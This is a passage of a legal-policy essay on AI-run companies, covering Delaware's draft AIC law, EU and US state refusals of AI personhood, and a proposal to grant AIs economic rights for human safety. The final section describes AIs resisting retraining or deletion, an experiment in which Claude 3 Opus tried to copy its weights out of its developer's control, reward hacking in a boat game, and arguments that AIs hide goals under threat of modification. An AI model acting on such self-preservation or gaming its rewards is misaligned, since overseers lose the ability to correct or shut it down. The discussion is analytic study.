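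These powers are a faster way to dissolve an individual company than anything in Argentina's article 14. The lack of review also applies to lenient decisions, so if the Secretary let a dangerous AIC continue, its competitors and neighbours couldn't use the administrative procedures law to challenge that decision in court.

The trial will give much less evidence about general withdrawal. It might involve a few dozen AICs whose members volunteered, sold only to other organisations and planned for closure from the start. Closing them on schedule would show that the procedure works, but not that a state could close 200,000 companies with employees, mortgages and household customers.

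### When the member dies

Under chapter 81, a human member's membership ends at death, and an AIC with no members dissolves at once. Unlike the uniform LLC act, the Delaware draft has no 90-day grace period, and section 81-205(d)(8) prevents the operating agreement from changing this rule. Bayern's memberless company therefore could not be an AIC.

The dead member's legal representative may wind up the company, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint a receiver for good reason. The AIC can keep trading for a reasonable time if that increases the value of its assets. It then pays its debts and gives the rest "to the member", who is dead. A court would probably give the money to the heirs, but the draft ought to name them as the recipients.

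The rule is hard on customers. If its owner died or went bankrupt, a solvent AIC with hundreds of contracts would have to close. The heirs couldn't keep it open by becoming members, because it would already have dissolved.

During the trial, no human would be a member of an AIC. If Ines died, her LLC would remain the AIC's member for as long as the LLC survived, and the AIC could keep operating.

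### A member with no human behind it

Chapter 81 doesn't require a company that serves as an AIC's member to have a human owner. Section 81-201(a) bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but an ordinary LLC isn't an AIC. Two Delaware LLCs that own each other would both seem to qualify. A memberless Delaware LLC would also seem to qualify, if Delaware's courts let such a company last. Ines's Virginia company wouldn't qualify, because only Delaware companies are eligible.

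The bar on AICs being members of other AICs also covers only direct membership. An AIC could own an ordinary LLC, and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC. The LLC might even become the member of the AIC that owns it, since section 81-502 lets a member transfer its whole interest to any eligible company. The member's duty to top up the AIC's capital would then mean little, because the member's money would come from the AIC.

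During the trial, officials could stop this. The application form asks for a human point of contact and the criminal records of key personnel, and the committee can reject any applicant. But the contact could be a hired lawyer who owns nothing and can't overrule the agent. If the legislature later made chapter 81 permanent without chapter 80, the committee would disappear. Under section 81-117, the Secretary of State must accept any filing that follows the law and her rules, so unless she made a rule about ownership, a company with no human behind it would be entitled to form an AIC. The AIC's profits would go to that company and need never reach a person. Requiring every chain of owners to end in a human would prevent this, and would also stop two LLCs from owning each other.

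### The critics and Comer's inquiry

Most critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the most likely result is "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield will encourage companies to use riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield would be a company's incentive to join, and the fire example suggests that the draft hasn't yet settled who is liable.

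David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". He has a good case. An AI agent called Luna has managed a San Francisco shop's stock and prices and hired its staff since April 2026, as Quinn describes, and it didn't need Delaware's law to do so. Ines can already put an agent in charge of an ordinary LLC and keep her limited liability, with no minimum capital and no duty to log every action. The AIC would add legal certainty and a chance to be excused from state regulations, but Callahan and another member of the subcommittee couldn't say which regulations applicants would want to avoid.

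Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm AI-run companies could do, and that the state has published little about how it would choose participants. The draft's deadlines give him some reason for concern. The Secretary of State has ten business days to review an application and consult other agencies, and the committee normally has to decide within 30 days of the filing. However, the other agencies can veto exemptions from the rules they enforce.

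On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Meyer with concerns that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from "responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the state's rules to lock out competitors. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he demanded documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer pointed out that an election was five days away and said he would wait for the politics to calm down.

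Comer's suspicion of capture had some basis. Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI legal services and leads the partnership developing the industry framework for AICs. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objected that the official who would run the scheme had presented it with the founder of a firm helping to build it. The state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media. The sum is small, and Griffith says her subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State. But Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements they had.

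The Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer should lose his chairmanship in January, which may end his inquiry.

### Would the companies go offshore?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run companies won't work. If the United States doesn't give these companies a legal way to operate accountably, they write, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Critics whom Fasken summarises call this a false choice, because AI can be used within companies that humans run.

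The offshore argument is weakest for the operators who worry people most, because someone who wants to avoid the courts wouldn't volunteer for a scheme that requires a named member, capital and a log open to inspection. The argument is stronger for honest businesses that want suppliers and banks to trust their agents, which an AIC's public filing might help with. But these businesses also have the most to lose by moving to a country whose courts their customers don't trust.

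The sponsors have also described present law differently. Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that an agent probably couldn't start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Both can be right, since an agent might run a company that a human had formed. In that case Delaware could deal with much of the problem by changing its LLC statute, and banning ownerless LLCs would do more to keep such companies within reach of the courts than adding an optional new form.

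### Fees, rivals and the vote to renew

Delaware's draft act would lapse on its expiry date unless its supporters passed an extension, whereas a permanent law stays in force until its opponents win a majority for repeal. Passing the act takes three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax. An extension would probably need the same share because it would keep the $1,000 annual tax in force, so a little over two-fifths of either house could block it.

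Delaware, however, has a financial interest in the new type of company. More than two million companies have their legal home in the state, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Delaware received another $420 million a year from abandoned accounts at banks and other companies registered there, according to a 2025 report by WHYY. The official forecast for fiscal 2028 shows no growth in revenue from the corporate franchise, according to Delaware Public Media's *Money and Politics in Delaware* (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", and Burns sees the liability shield as a way to bring that money in.

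The trial would raise very little money, since a hundred AICs would together pay $100,000 a year in tax. If chapter 81 became permanent and 200,000 companies used it, they would pay $200 million a year, a tenth of what Delaware now collects from incorporations. The legislature could let the act expire in 2030 with almost no effect on the budget, but repealing it in 2040 might mean cutting services or raising other taxes.

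Competition between states could create that pressure sooner. Texas and Nevada have been changing their laws for the past four years to attract companies, and several well-known ones have left Delaware for them. Fasken calls this a crisis for Delaware. If Texas offered a permanent version of the AIC in 2029, Delaware's legislators would expect to lose business if they let theirs expire. Other states would generally have to accept the Texan companies under the internal affairs doctrine. The investor Mark Cuban urged governors to let AI agents form companies because "First to market makes a killing", and Meyer replied, "On it!" That exchange makes LoPucki's prediction that states would compete to offer the loosest rules for AI-run companies seem more plausible.

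Delaware also has a reason to hold back. Burns warned that the federal government could destroy the state's incorporation business by taking over company law, and the corporate governance specialist Charles Elson told Delaware Public Media that the AIC plan had strengthened the case for a federal takeover. A federal rule would end competition between states on this question. The threat may restrain Delaware even if Congress never acts, because the state would be risking $2 billion a year for a new company form that might bring in $200 million.

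The legislators who vote on an extension would get most of their evidence from the people who run the trial. The public can't obtain participants' records under the state's freedom of information law. Four legislators would sit on the sandbox committee as non-voting members, but they would have to keep the records confidential. The committee would write the final report, and its chair would be the Secretary of State, whose department would collect the fees. Delaware's auditor can already see the records, so the legislature could ask the auditor for a public report at least six months before the act expires.

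## Laws that refuse legal status to AI: the European Parliament's electronic person and US state bans

Argentina and Delaware are deciding whether to allow AI-run companies. The European Union considered a legal status for robots almost ten years earlier and dropped the idea, and two US states have since passed laws against recognising AI as a person. These refusals mostly concern the AI itself, and most of the bans don't cover companies that an AI merely controls.

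### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on liability for robots. Members of the Parliament worried that if a robot made its own decisions, the people it injured might be unable to trace their injury to anyone's mistake, and the usual rules might not identify anybody who had to pay.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) gave the Commission six options to study, most of them concerning insurance and compensation funds. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars, and a fund could pay when no insurance applied. Manufacturers and users who paid into a fund could get limited liability in return, and a public register would show what money was available to cover damage by each robot. Under the last option, in paragraph 59(f), the most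 sophisticated robots could in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

So the status was mainly a way to pay for damage. Paragraph 59(f) doesn't mention a robot's right to keep its earnings, or explain where it would get the money for compensation. The Parliament also insisted that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. It asked for a definition of a smart robot that included "at least a minor physical support", so an agent that is only software on a server, like the one that orders kettles for Ines, would probably not have qualified.

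The plan was also hard to reconcile with paragraph 52 of the same resolution, which rules out limiting a victim's damages merely because a machine caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. Suppose a delivery robot with €20,000 in its fund injures a cyclist, who is owed €100,000. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist loses €80,000. Complying with paragraph 52 would require an owner or insurer to pay the rest, in which case the cyclist might as well have claimed against them from the start.

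### The experts' letter

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 asking it not to create the status. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April, according to Euronews (2018), and they called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The letter had 257 signatures by 8 June, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of the signatories.

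The letter's signatories disputed the Parliament's premise that nobody could prove who was liable for a self-learning robot. They thought it overestimated the robots of the day and drew heavily on science fiction. Researchers at a seminar in Utrecht that May agreed that it was still possible to trace the humans involved. The RENFORCE Blog adds that an autonomous decision is hard to define, because even the Game of Life, a program that applies a few simple rules to a grid of squares, could be described as making decisions.

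The letter then considered three legal models for the status and rejected each of them. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the argument:

- If the model were a human being, the robot would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- If it were a company, there would have to be humans behind the robot to represent and direct it, and there are none.
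- If it were a trust, a human trustee would still be responsible in the end, so the complicated arrangement would not solve the liability problem.

The first objection fails against a narrow grant, because companies own property without claiming citizenship. The second accurately describes ordinary companies, but Bayern's memberless LLC is designed to operate without the humans. The dispute is over whether the law should allow that, which the signatories couldn't settle by describing how companies usually work. The third seems right, although a reader who wants a human in charge might see the trustee as an advantage.

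The signatories' best argument was that the status would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, a warning reported in MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018). A manufacturer that expects to pay the cyclist €100,000 has more incentive to build a safe robot than one whose loss is capped at the €20,000 it paid into a fund.

### What the EU did instead

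The Commission never proposed the status. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, describes opposition from member states, which doubted that it would fit their own liability law, and from industry, which expected more paperwork. Some also doubted that the EU had the power to create it. Sybe de Vries suggested at the Utrecht seminar that the EU's authority over the internal market might conceivably be enough, but an entirely new body of civil law for robots would be difficult to create on that basis.

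The EU instead put duties on the people and companies that make and use AI. The AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk and requires human oversight for the high-risk ones. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, in some cases by reversing the burden of proof. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, citing a lack of agreement.

The withdrawn directive concerned claims against people and companies and offered AI no status, so Baeyaert reads too much into the withdrawal by treating it as a further rejection of electronic personhood. The withdrawal matters because the EU has now dropped both the electronic person and the main proposal for helping victims without creating one, so some of the difficulty that worried the Parliament in 2017 remains.

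Baeyaert himself criticises formal status because an AI, unlike a company, would not automatically have directors and officers whom a court can hold to account, or shareholders with money at stake. Its developer could also blame the AI for a design fault. He calls this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. He prefers strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and product liability. But he concedes that both need an identifiable defendant and a clear chain of causes, which may be missing when many firms have contributed to one system.

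He therefore leaves room for a narrow, registered status in particular fields, as long as humans remain ultimately liable. One version he discusses places that liability on whoever registered the system. The cyclist would then get €20,000 from the fund and €80,000 from the registrant. Compulsory insurance would also protect the cyclist, without creating a new legal person. The register is the more useful part, because the cyclist could use it to find out whom to sue.

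Baeyaert wrote in September 2025 that no major jurisdiction had endorsed personhood for AI. The drafts in Argentina and Delaware haven't changed that, because both give legal personality to a company rather than to the software. A law against AI personhood could therefore leave such companies unaffected.

### Idaho, Utah and North Dakota

Idaho passed the first American ban in 2022. Tammy Nichols, the state representative behind it, wanted to stop campaigners from winning rights for animals and nature, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*; AI was a secondary target. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that she warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots. Her first version was House Bill 647. The version that became law was House Bill 720, according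 to the Idaho Freedom Foundation's analysis.

Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The statute also preserves the status of any company or other entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022.

Idaho's statute doesn't list any legal capacities, so its reach depends on what "personhood" means. Under the Orthodox View, it bars an AI from owning even a bank account. Under Kurki's Bundle Theory, a court might find that it still allows an AI one or two capacities. The legislators probably intended the wider ban.

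An LLC that an AI controls appears to be outside the statute on either theory. The state grants personhood to the LLC, which is not artificial intelligence even if its operating agreement leaves every decision to a program. Linda Halsey, in a 2024 article that Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal the AI part of the ban because it conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies that run on AI. The two rules are in tension, but a court can apply both without contradiction. The problem is more that the ban is weak, since an AI agent can use, through a company, the status that the state refuses it.

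Utah followed in 2024 with a statute that says a governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and a long list of other things. Idaho's text doesn't mention recognition. If another country made AI systems legal persons, Utah's courts and agencies would have to disregard that status, whereas an Idaho judge could accept it by arguing that Idaho hadn't granted anything.

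Companies in Utah are still legal persons, although the sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a Senate committee that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". Utah also gives limited liability to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), so a program that cannot be a legal person there may still largely govern a legally recognised organisation.

North Dakota has no ban, though people sometimes cite it as a third example. A 2023 bill there would have denied personhood, "or any right personhood entails", to AI, animals, inanimate objects and corporations. That wording would have covered AI-run corporations, but it would also have abolished every other corporation's status. According to Liebman, legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

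### Ohio's House Bill 469

Ohio's bill names particular capacities. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary for legislators, lists what an AI system could not be:

- a person of any kind;
- a spouse or domestic partner;
- an officer, director or manager of a company, or anything similar;
- the owner, controller or title holder of any property.

Any attempt to appoint an AI to a company office would be void. Property associated with an AI would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". This is an unusually direct rule on who gets an AI's income, but it is incomplete. If an agent built by one firm earned $90,000 in its own wallet while running a shop for another, both firms could claim the money, and the analysis includes no rule for choosing between them.

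The ban on company offices comes much closer to covering Bayern's technique than Idaho's law does, because an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an agent decides gives that agent a role very like a manager's. Ines could try to get round the ban by naming a cousin as manager and having the cousin approve whatever the agent proposed. The bill doesn't expressly require a human manager to understand the agent or be able to stop it. But it lets a court find an AI's owner negligent for failing to keep proper oversight and control, which would give the owner some reason to choose a better manager.

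The bill's liability rules have a gap for memberless companies. They hold an AI's user or owner responsible for harm it causes, but the bill defines "owner" to include a corporation or any other legally recognised entity. If a memberless LLC owns its agent's computers and software, the LLC is the responsible owner, so responsibility ends with a company that has no human in it. The older rules on electronic contracts have the same weakness.

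Another part of the bill might sometimes close this gap. A claimant could hold a parent company, controlling entity or "key stakeholder" liable by showing that somebody deliberately underfunded an AI company to avoid paying damages, or used the corporate structure to deflect liability. If Ines had put $10,000 into a company whose agent could foreseeably do $1 million of damage, and then withdrawn, a victim could argue that she was a key stakeholder. That would be harder to argue if she had funded the company properly and left ten years before the damage.

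The bill's definition of AI is also very broad. It covers software that simulates humanlike problem solving by "rules-based logic", which could include a program that calculates how a firm divides its profits. That program isn't a manager, but if the firm's owners agreed to follow its output on more and more decisions, it would eventually be unclear whether it had become one.

Thad Claggett introduced the Ohio bill on 23 September 2025. A House committee held three hearings that autumn, with the Alliance for Secure AI in favour and the technology industry group TechNet against, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). The last was on 13 November, and the committee had held no more by July 2026. Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025 and again in 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would also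 deny AI systems personhood and bar them from marrying or holding office in a company.

### Federal law

A federal statute could settle AI's legal status for every state at once. When Baeyaert surveyed federal law on AI in 2025, it was still fragmented, and agencies were assigning responsibility to people and companies under existing rules. The nearest thing to a federal decision on status is *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under the Patent Act because an inventor must be a natural person. The ruling interprets one statute and has little bearing on whether an AI could own property, which a company can do without being a natural person.

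Federal policy might also undo the state bans. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the California Law Review, notes that states have continued to regulate AI despite the Trump administration's efforts to stop them. The wording of a federal law against state AI rules would determine whether it covered Idaho's two-sentence ban, which places no duties on AI developers and only restricts whom the state may treat as a person.

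The US Constitution also limits state bans, because if federal courts found that an AI had constitutional rights, a state could not take them away. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) observes that defendants in chatbot lawsuits now raise free speech defences, which it regards as very close to a claim of AI personhood. That seems overstated, because a company can claim free speech protection for itself or its users without treating the chatbot as a speaker.

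### A Virginia company with customers in Idaho and Ohio

Suppose Ines's memberless LLC, formed in Virginia, sells $3,000 worth of kettles to a café in Boise, Idaho. The café doesn't pay, and the LLC sues. The café's lawyer objects that the real plaintiff is an AI, which cannot be a legal person under Idaho law.

The objection should fail because the plaintiff is an LLC, which Virginia made a legal person, and under the internal affairs doctrine Virginia law decides whether it needs a member. Idaho's ban would let the court turn away the agent if it sued in its own name, and would let a county refuse to record a deed naming the agent as owner of a warehouse. But the LLC can sue and own the warehouse in its own name, so the ban doesn't deny the business anything it needs.

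If the café were in Columbus, Ohio, and House Bill 469 had become law, the café could argue that the agent's position as manager was void, so nobody had made a valid contract for the LLC. The court would first have to decide whether the ban on AI managers applies to a Virginia company. As Strohacker summarizes it, the ban isn't limited to companies formed in Ohio. A state's courts also normally follow their own legislature's statute over a general doctrine, unless the Constitution prevents it.

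Even then the café would probably have to pay. The agent can be the company's tool without being its manager, and the law attributes what a tool does to the company that uses it. A court would also be reluctant to let the café keep the kettles without paying. The LLC might have more trouble bringing the lawsuit, because somebody has to authorise it. If the agent can't, and there are no members, the only human left may be a lawyer Ines hired, who has authority to defend the company but not to sue on its behalf.

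Ohio has more power over future business than over past sales. It could require any company that rents premises or holds a licence there to name a human who can stop its agent, and refuse the licence if the company couldn't. It could also keep such companies out of public contracts. A rule that applied equally to Ohio's own companies would have the best chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, since courts are suspicious of states that burden only outsiders. Refusing to register the LLC at all would be harder. The uniform LLC act doesn't let a state turn away an out-of-state LLC merely because its home state has different company law, so a state that follows the act would need to amend it first.

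Ohio couldn't dissolve the LLC, because only Virginia can. It could tax what the company earned from customers in Ohio, but the ownerless company would keep the rest. If the LLC gave up its premises and sold only through a website, there would be few licences Ohio could still refuse it.

Utah's rule against recognition could hurt its own residents. Suppose a foreign country made an AI a legal person, and a supplier in Salt Lake City sold it $40,000 of equipment on credit. If the AI didn't pay and a Utah court refused to recognise it, the supplier might have no defendant to sue. The supplier could look for a human owner, but under the foreign law there might not be one. A better statute would stop such an AI from claiming rights in the state but still let creditors collect from its assets, much as courts already let creditors claim against a ship.

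### Whether to ban early

The best reason to pass a ban now is that it would disrupt almost nobody. When Idaho acted in 2022, no landlord, lender or customer there depended on an AI's capacity to own property. A state that waited would have to deal with the leases and debts of companies already trading. Claggett also wants a ban in place before AI becomes part of daily life. He told News From The States that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

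However, a ban on AI personhood does less than this argument implies. American law already treats AI as property, so a ban like Idaho's changes very little on the day it passes. Its main effect is to stop courts and agencies from extending legal status to AI case by case. That may be worthwhile, since people could come to rely on a series of small rulings before any legislature had voted. But the ban leaves the company route open, and only a change in company law would close it.

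Liebman argues that courts, rather than legislatures, should keep deciding questions of personhood, and that supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws relied on invented or misleading examples. His evidence is mostly about animals and nature. It is less persuasive for AI companies, whose income and debts raise tax and insurance questions that a judge can't settle in one lawsuit. But if the drafters of the bans were thinking about animals, that would help explain why the bans don't cover those companies.

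A ban can also become harder to reverse. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient "for all legal purposes", in Strohacker's summary, which would settle by statute a question that scientists might later answer differently. Once a party has campaigned on such a declaration, its legislators may find it awkward to revisit, whatever the evidence. Liebman's deeper worry is that calling something a nonperson makes it easier to excuse harming it. If some future AI could suffer, the people defending it would have to make their case against an existing ban.

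The other common objection is that the activity will move elsewhere. This objection is strong against a ban on forming AI companies, because a founder can file papers in another state without moving the business. The state with the ban then loses the filing fees, and the company still operates there. The objection is weaker against conditions on trading, since a company that leaves to avoid them also loses its customers. A large state or the EU could require companies to have a human who can be reached and expect many to comply, though a smaller market such as Idaho would have less bargaining power.

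All of these laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, including Utah's, which forbids governmental entities to grant AI personhood. Idaho's bill went from introduction to the governor's signature in thirty days, from 1 to 31 March 2022 (BillTrack50, 2022), and a repeal could pass as quickly. Few people would lose by a repeal, because hardly anyone signs a lease or lends money relying on AI having no rights. A state that is unsure can therefore refuse now and reconsider later with little harm, but its refusal won't stop people from coming to rely on companies formed in a state that grants AI legal status.

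## The proposal to give AIs economic rights for human safety

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people will be in more danger if highly capable AIs have no legal rights. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want to let such AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. An AI that gained from trading with people would then have a reason not to fight them. Ohio's House Bill 469, by contrast, would stop an AI from owning anything.

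Salib and Goldstein's safety proposal would give AIs more than the drafts in Argentina and Delaware would, because an AI would keep what it earned. An automated company or an AIC has an owner who is entitled to the profits, and so does the A-corp, which Salib and Goldstein also helped design. Under the safety proposal, the company that built the AI would lose the AI's earnings, and other people would gain only from what the AI sold them or paid in tax.

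### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein's proposal concerns an AI whose goals conflict with people's, though it doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. It can predict how others will respond to what it does, and its abilities are roughly human, so it might win a fight with humanity but couldn't count on it. People can simply switch off a much weaker AI, and law could do little about a much stronger one.

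An AI's goals could conflict with people's by accident, because developers train an AI by rewarding what it does instead of writing its goals into it. For example, one AI learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by earning points for hitting balloons along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons over and over, and never finished the race.

Under current law, the company that builds an AI can delete or retrain it. If the AI's goals overlap 40% with the company's, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals once it has been replaced, so it has a reason to resist. The government would back the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable the government too. Either side could regroup after a limited attack, so each would try to defeat the other permanently.

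Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing whatever would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

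If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, and it depends on some assumptions, such as that attacking is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that a different game might fit, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other does. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape.

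Some evidence suggests that AI systems resist being changed. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. They gave the model an opportunity to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere outside the company's control. In one setting that involved retraining, it tried to do so 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about new training. So a model can react to the threat of retraining, but the experiment didn't test whether legal rights would make it behave better.

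### Why promises and punishments fail

A law punishing AIs that hurt people wouldn't deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, because that AI would have nothing more to lose.

Humans could instead promise not to delete the AI, or give it a legal right to some minimum treatment, while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this, humans who exploit an obedient AI get 3,500 rather than 5,000, and the AI gets the other 1,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. This peace is strange because it depends on the exploitation continuing. If humans left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

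The peace is also fragile. Suppose attacks are a little more destructive, so that a side that attacks unopposed gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division of 3,999 will satisfy both.

The AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Humans would lose whatever the right gave the AI, so they would always be tempted to take it back. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also be tempted to attack while they could still win, and an AI that foresaw this would attack first.

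Putting a promise not to destroy each other in a contract wouldn't help, because if one party broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue, and there might be no court to hear the case.

### How small trades change the payoffs

Suppose an AI wants computing power for a project of its own, and Ines has spare servers. It could offer to plan her shop's stock for a month in exchange for a week on the servers. But if it does the work first, she can keep the plan and refuse to let it use them. The AI has little reason to make the offer, because under present law it couldn't sue her, and even if she kept her word, its owner could take the computing time.

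Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3 from such a deal if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a court can solve this one by enforcing the contract. A side that cheats then has to pay damages, which leaves each side with 2, so both do better by performing.

Each trade gains a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once and the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then do best by continuing to trade.

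They sometimes go further and call cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. Their own numbers don't support that, because an AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contract rights make peace a stable outcome, but war remains one too, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other.

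The trading also has to be open-ended, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, neither would lose any future trade by attacking then. Each would therefore expect an attack at that point and have a reason to strike one trade earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier trade, back to the first.

Proponents cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence reasonably supports a general tendency, but in all of these cases the two sides had similar abilities, and neither expected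 the other to outgrow it.

### Why contract, property and tort claims

The proposal relies mainly on contract rights, and the other two rights protect what the AI gets from its contracts. Without property rights, anyone could take the computing time that Ines had paid the AI. Without tort claims, which let people sue for compensation when they are harmed, Ines could threaten to destroy the AI unless it worked for nothing.

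Salib and Goldstein give an example of what can happen to traders without this protection. The Inquisition in Portugal targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they had. Foreigners who had lent money to a merchant couldn't recover it once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

The list isn't complete, since an AI would also need fair court procedures to enforce its contracts. But it might not need to sue over mere carelessness if it could protect itself well enough.

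Salib and Goldstein think political rights such as the vote are probably unnecessary for safety. They base their proposal only on how an AI behaves, which people can observe, and not on whether it can suffer, because philosophers and scientists disagree about how to tell.

Even without the vote, AIs could still spend money on politics, as Harari warned. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) suggests that the law could forbid AIs to run influence campaigns, but AIs would have a strong interest in how a legislature wrote that ban.

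### Assadi's argument from the fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people having something to sell. Guive Assadi offers an argument that doesn't require this. He works at Mechanize, a firm that sells AI training environments to leading AI companies. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, he imagines a future in which AIs do all the work and people live off what they own, such as land and shares. AIs would own property and earn wages, and nobody would own an AI.

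Assadi compares people in this future with Alaskans. Property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. He thinks they don't because everyone else would realise that their own property might be taken next, and people who expect to lose their property have less reason to work or invest. He expects AIs to leave human property alone for the same reason.

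He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could adopt a rule of taking property only from those who produce nothing, which would give useful AIs no reason to worry. Assadi replied that those AIs wouldn't stay useful. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The oldest still has some work but can see that the newer ones will replace it. Like humans, it will then have savings but nothing to sell, so it has a reason to oppose the rule now.

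This clever reply works only if AI keeps improving and old AIs are replaced instead of upgraded. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks it would be much easier to modify an AI than a human brain.

AIs could also choose to take property only from humans, rather than from anyone who is obsolete, since an AI can become obsolete but can't become human. In the nineteenth century, the United States took Native American land on a huge scale, while settlers' property remained secure enough for them to keep investing in it. Taking one group's property can leave other owners feeling secure if they believe the expropriation won't spread to them.

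If Assadi is right, withdrawing economic rights from all AIs would be dangerous for a reason that doesn't apply to companies. A legislature that did this would show AIs that the strong may take property from the weak, a principle people would be relying on them to reject. He wouldn't give the rights to every AI, though. He said it made no sense to give property to Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when he spoke, because an AI should first have goals that stay the same across situations.

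### Ownership that nobody could take away

Sekatskaya, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Cologne, goes further. In a paper dated 16 November 2026, she argues that controlling AIs by threatening to modify or delete them teaches them to hide their real goals. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which deleting a qualifying AI would be a crime. The AI would also own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and this ownership would be "unalienable", like a human's right to bodily integrity.

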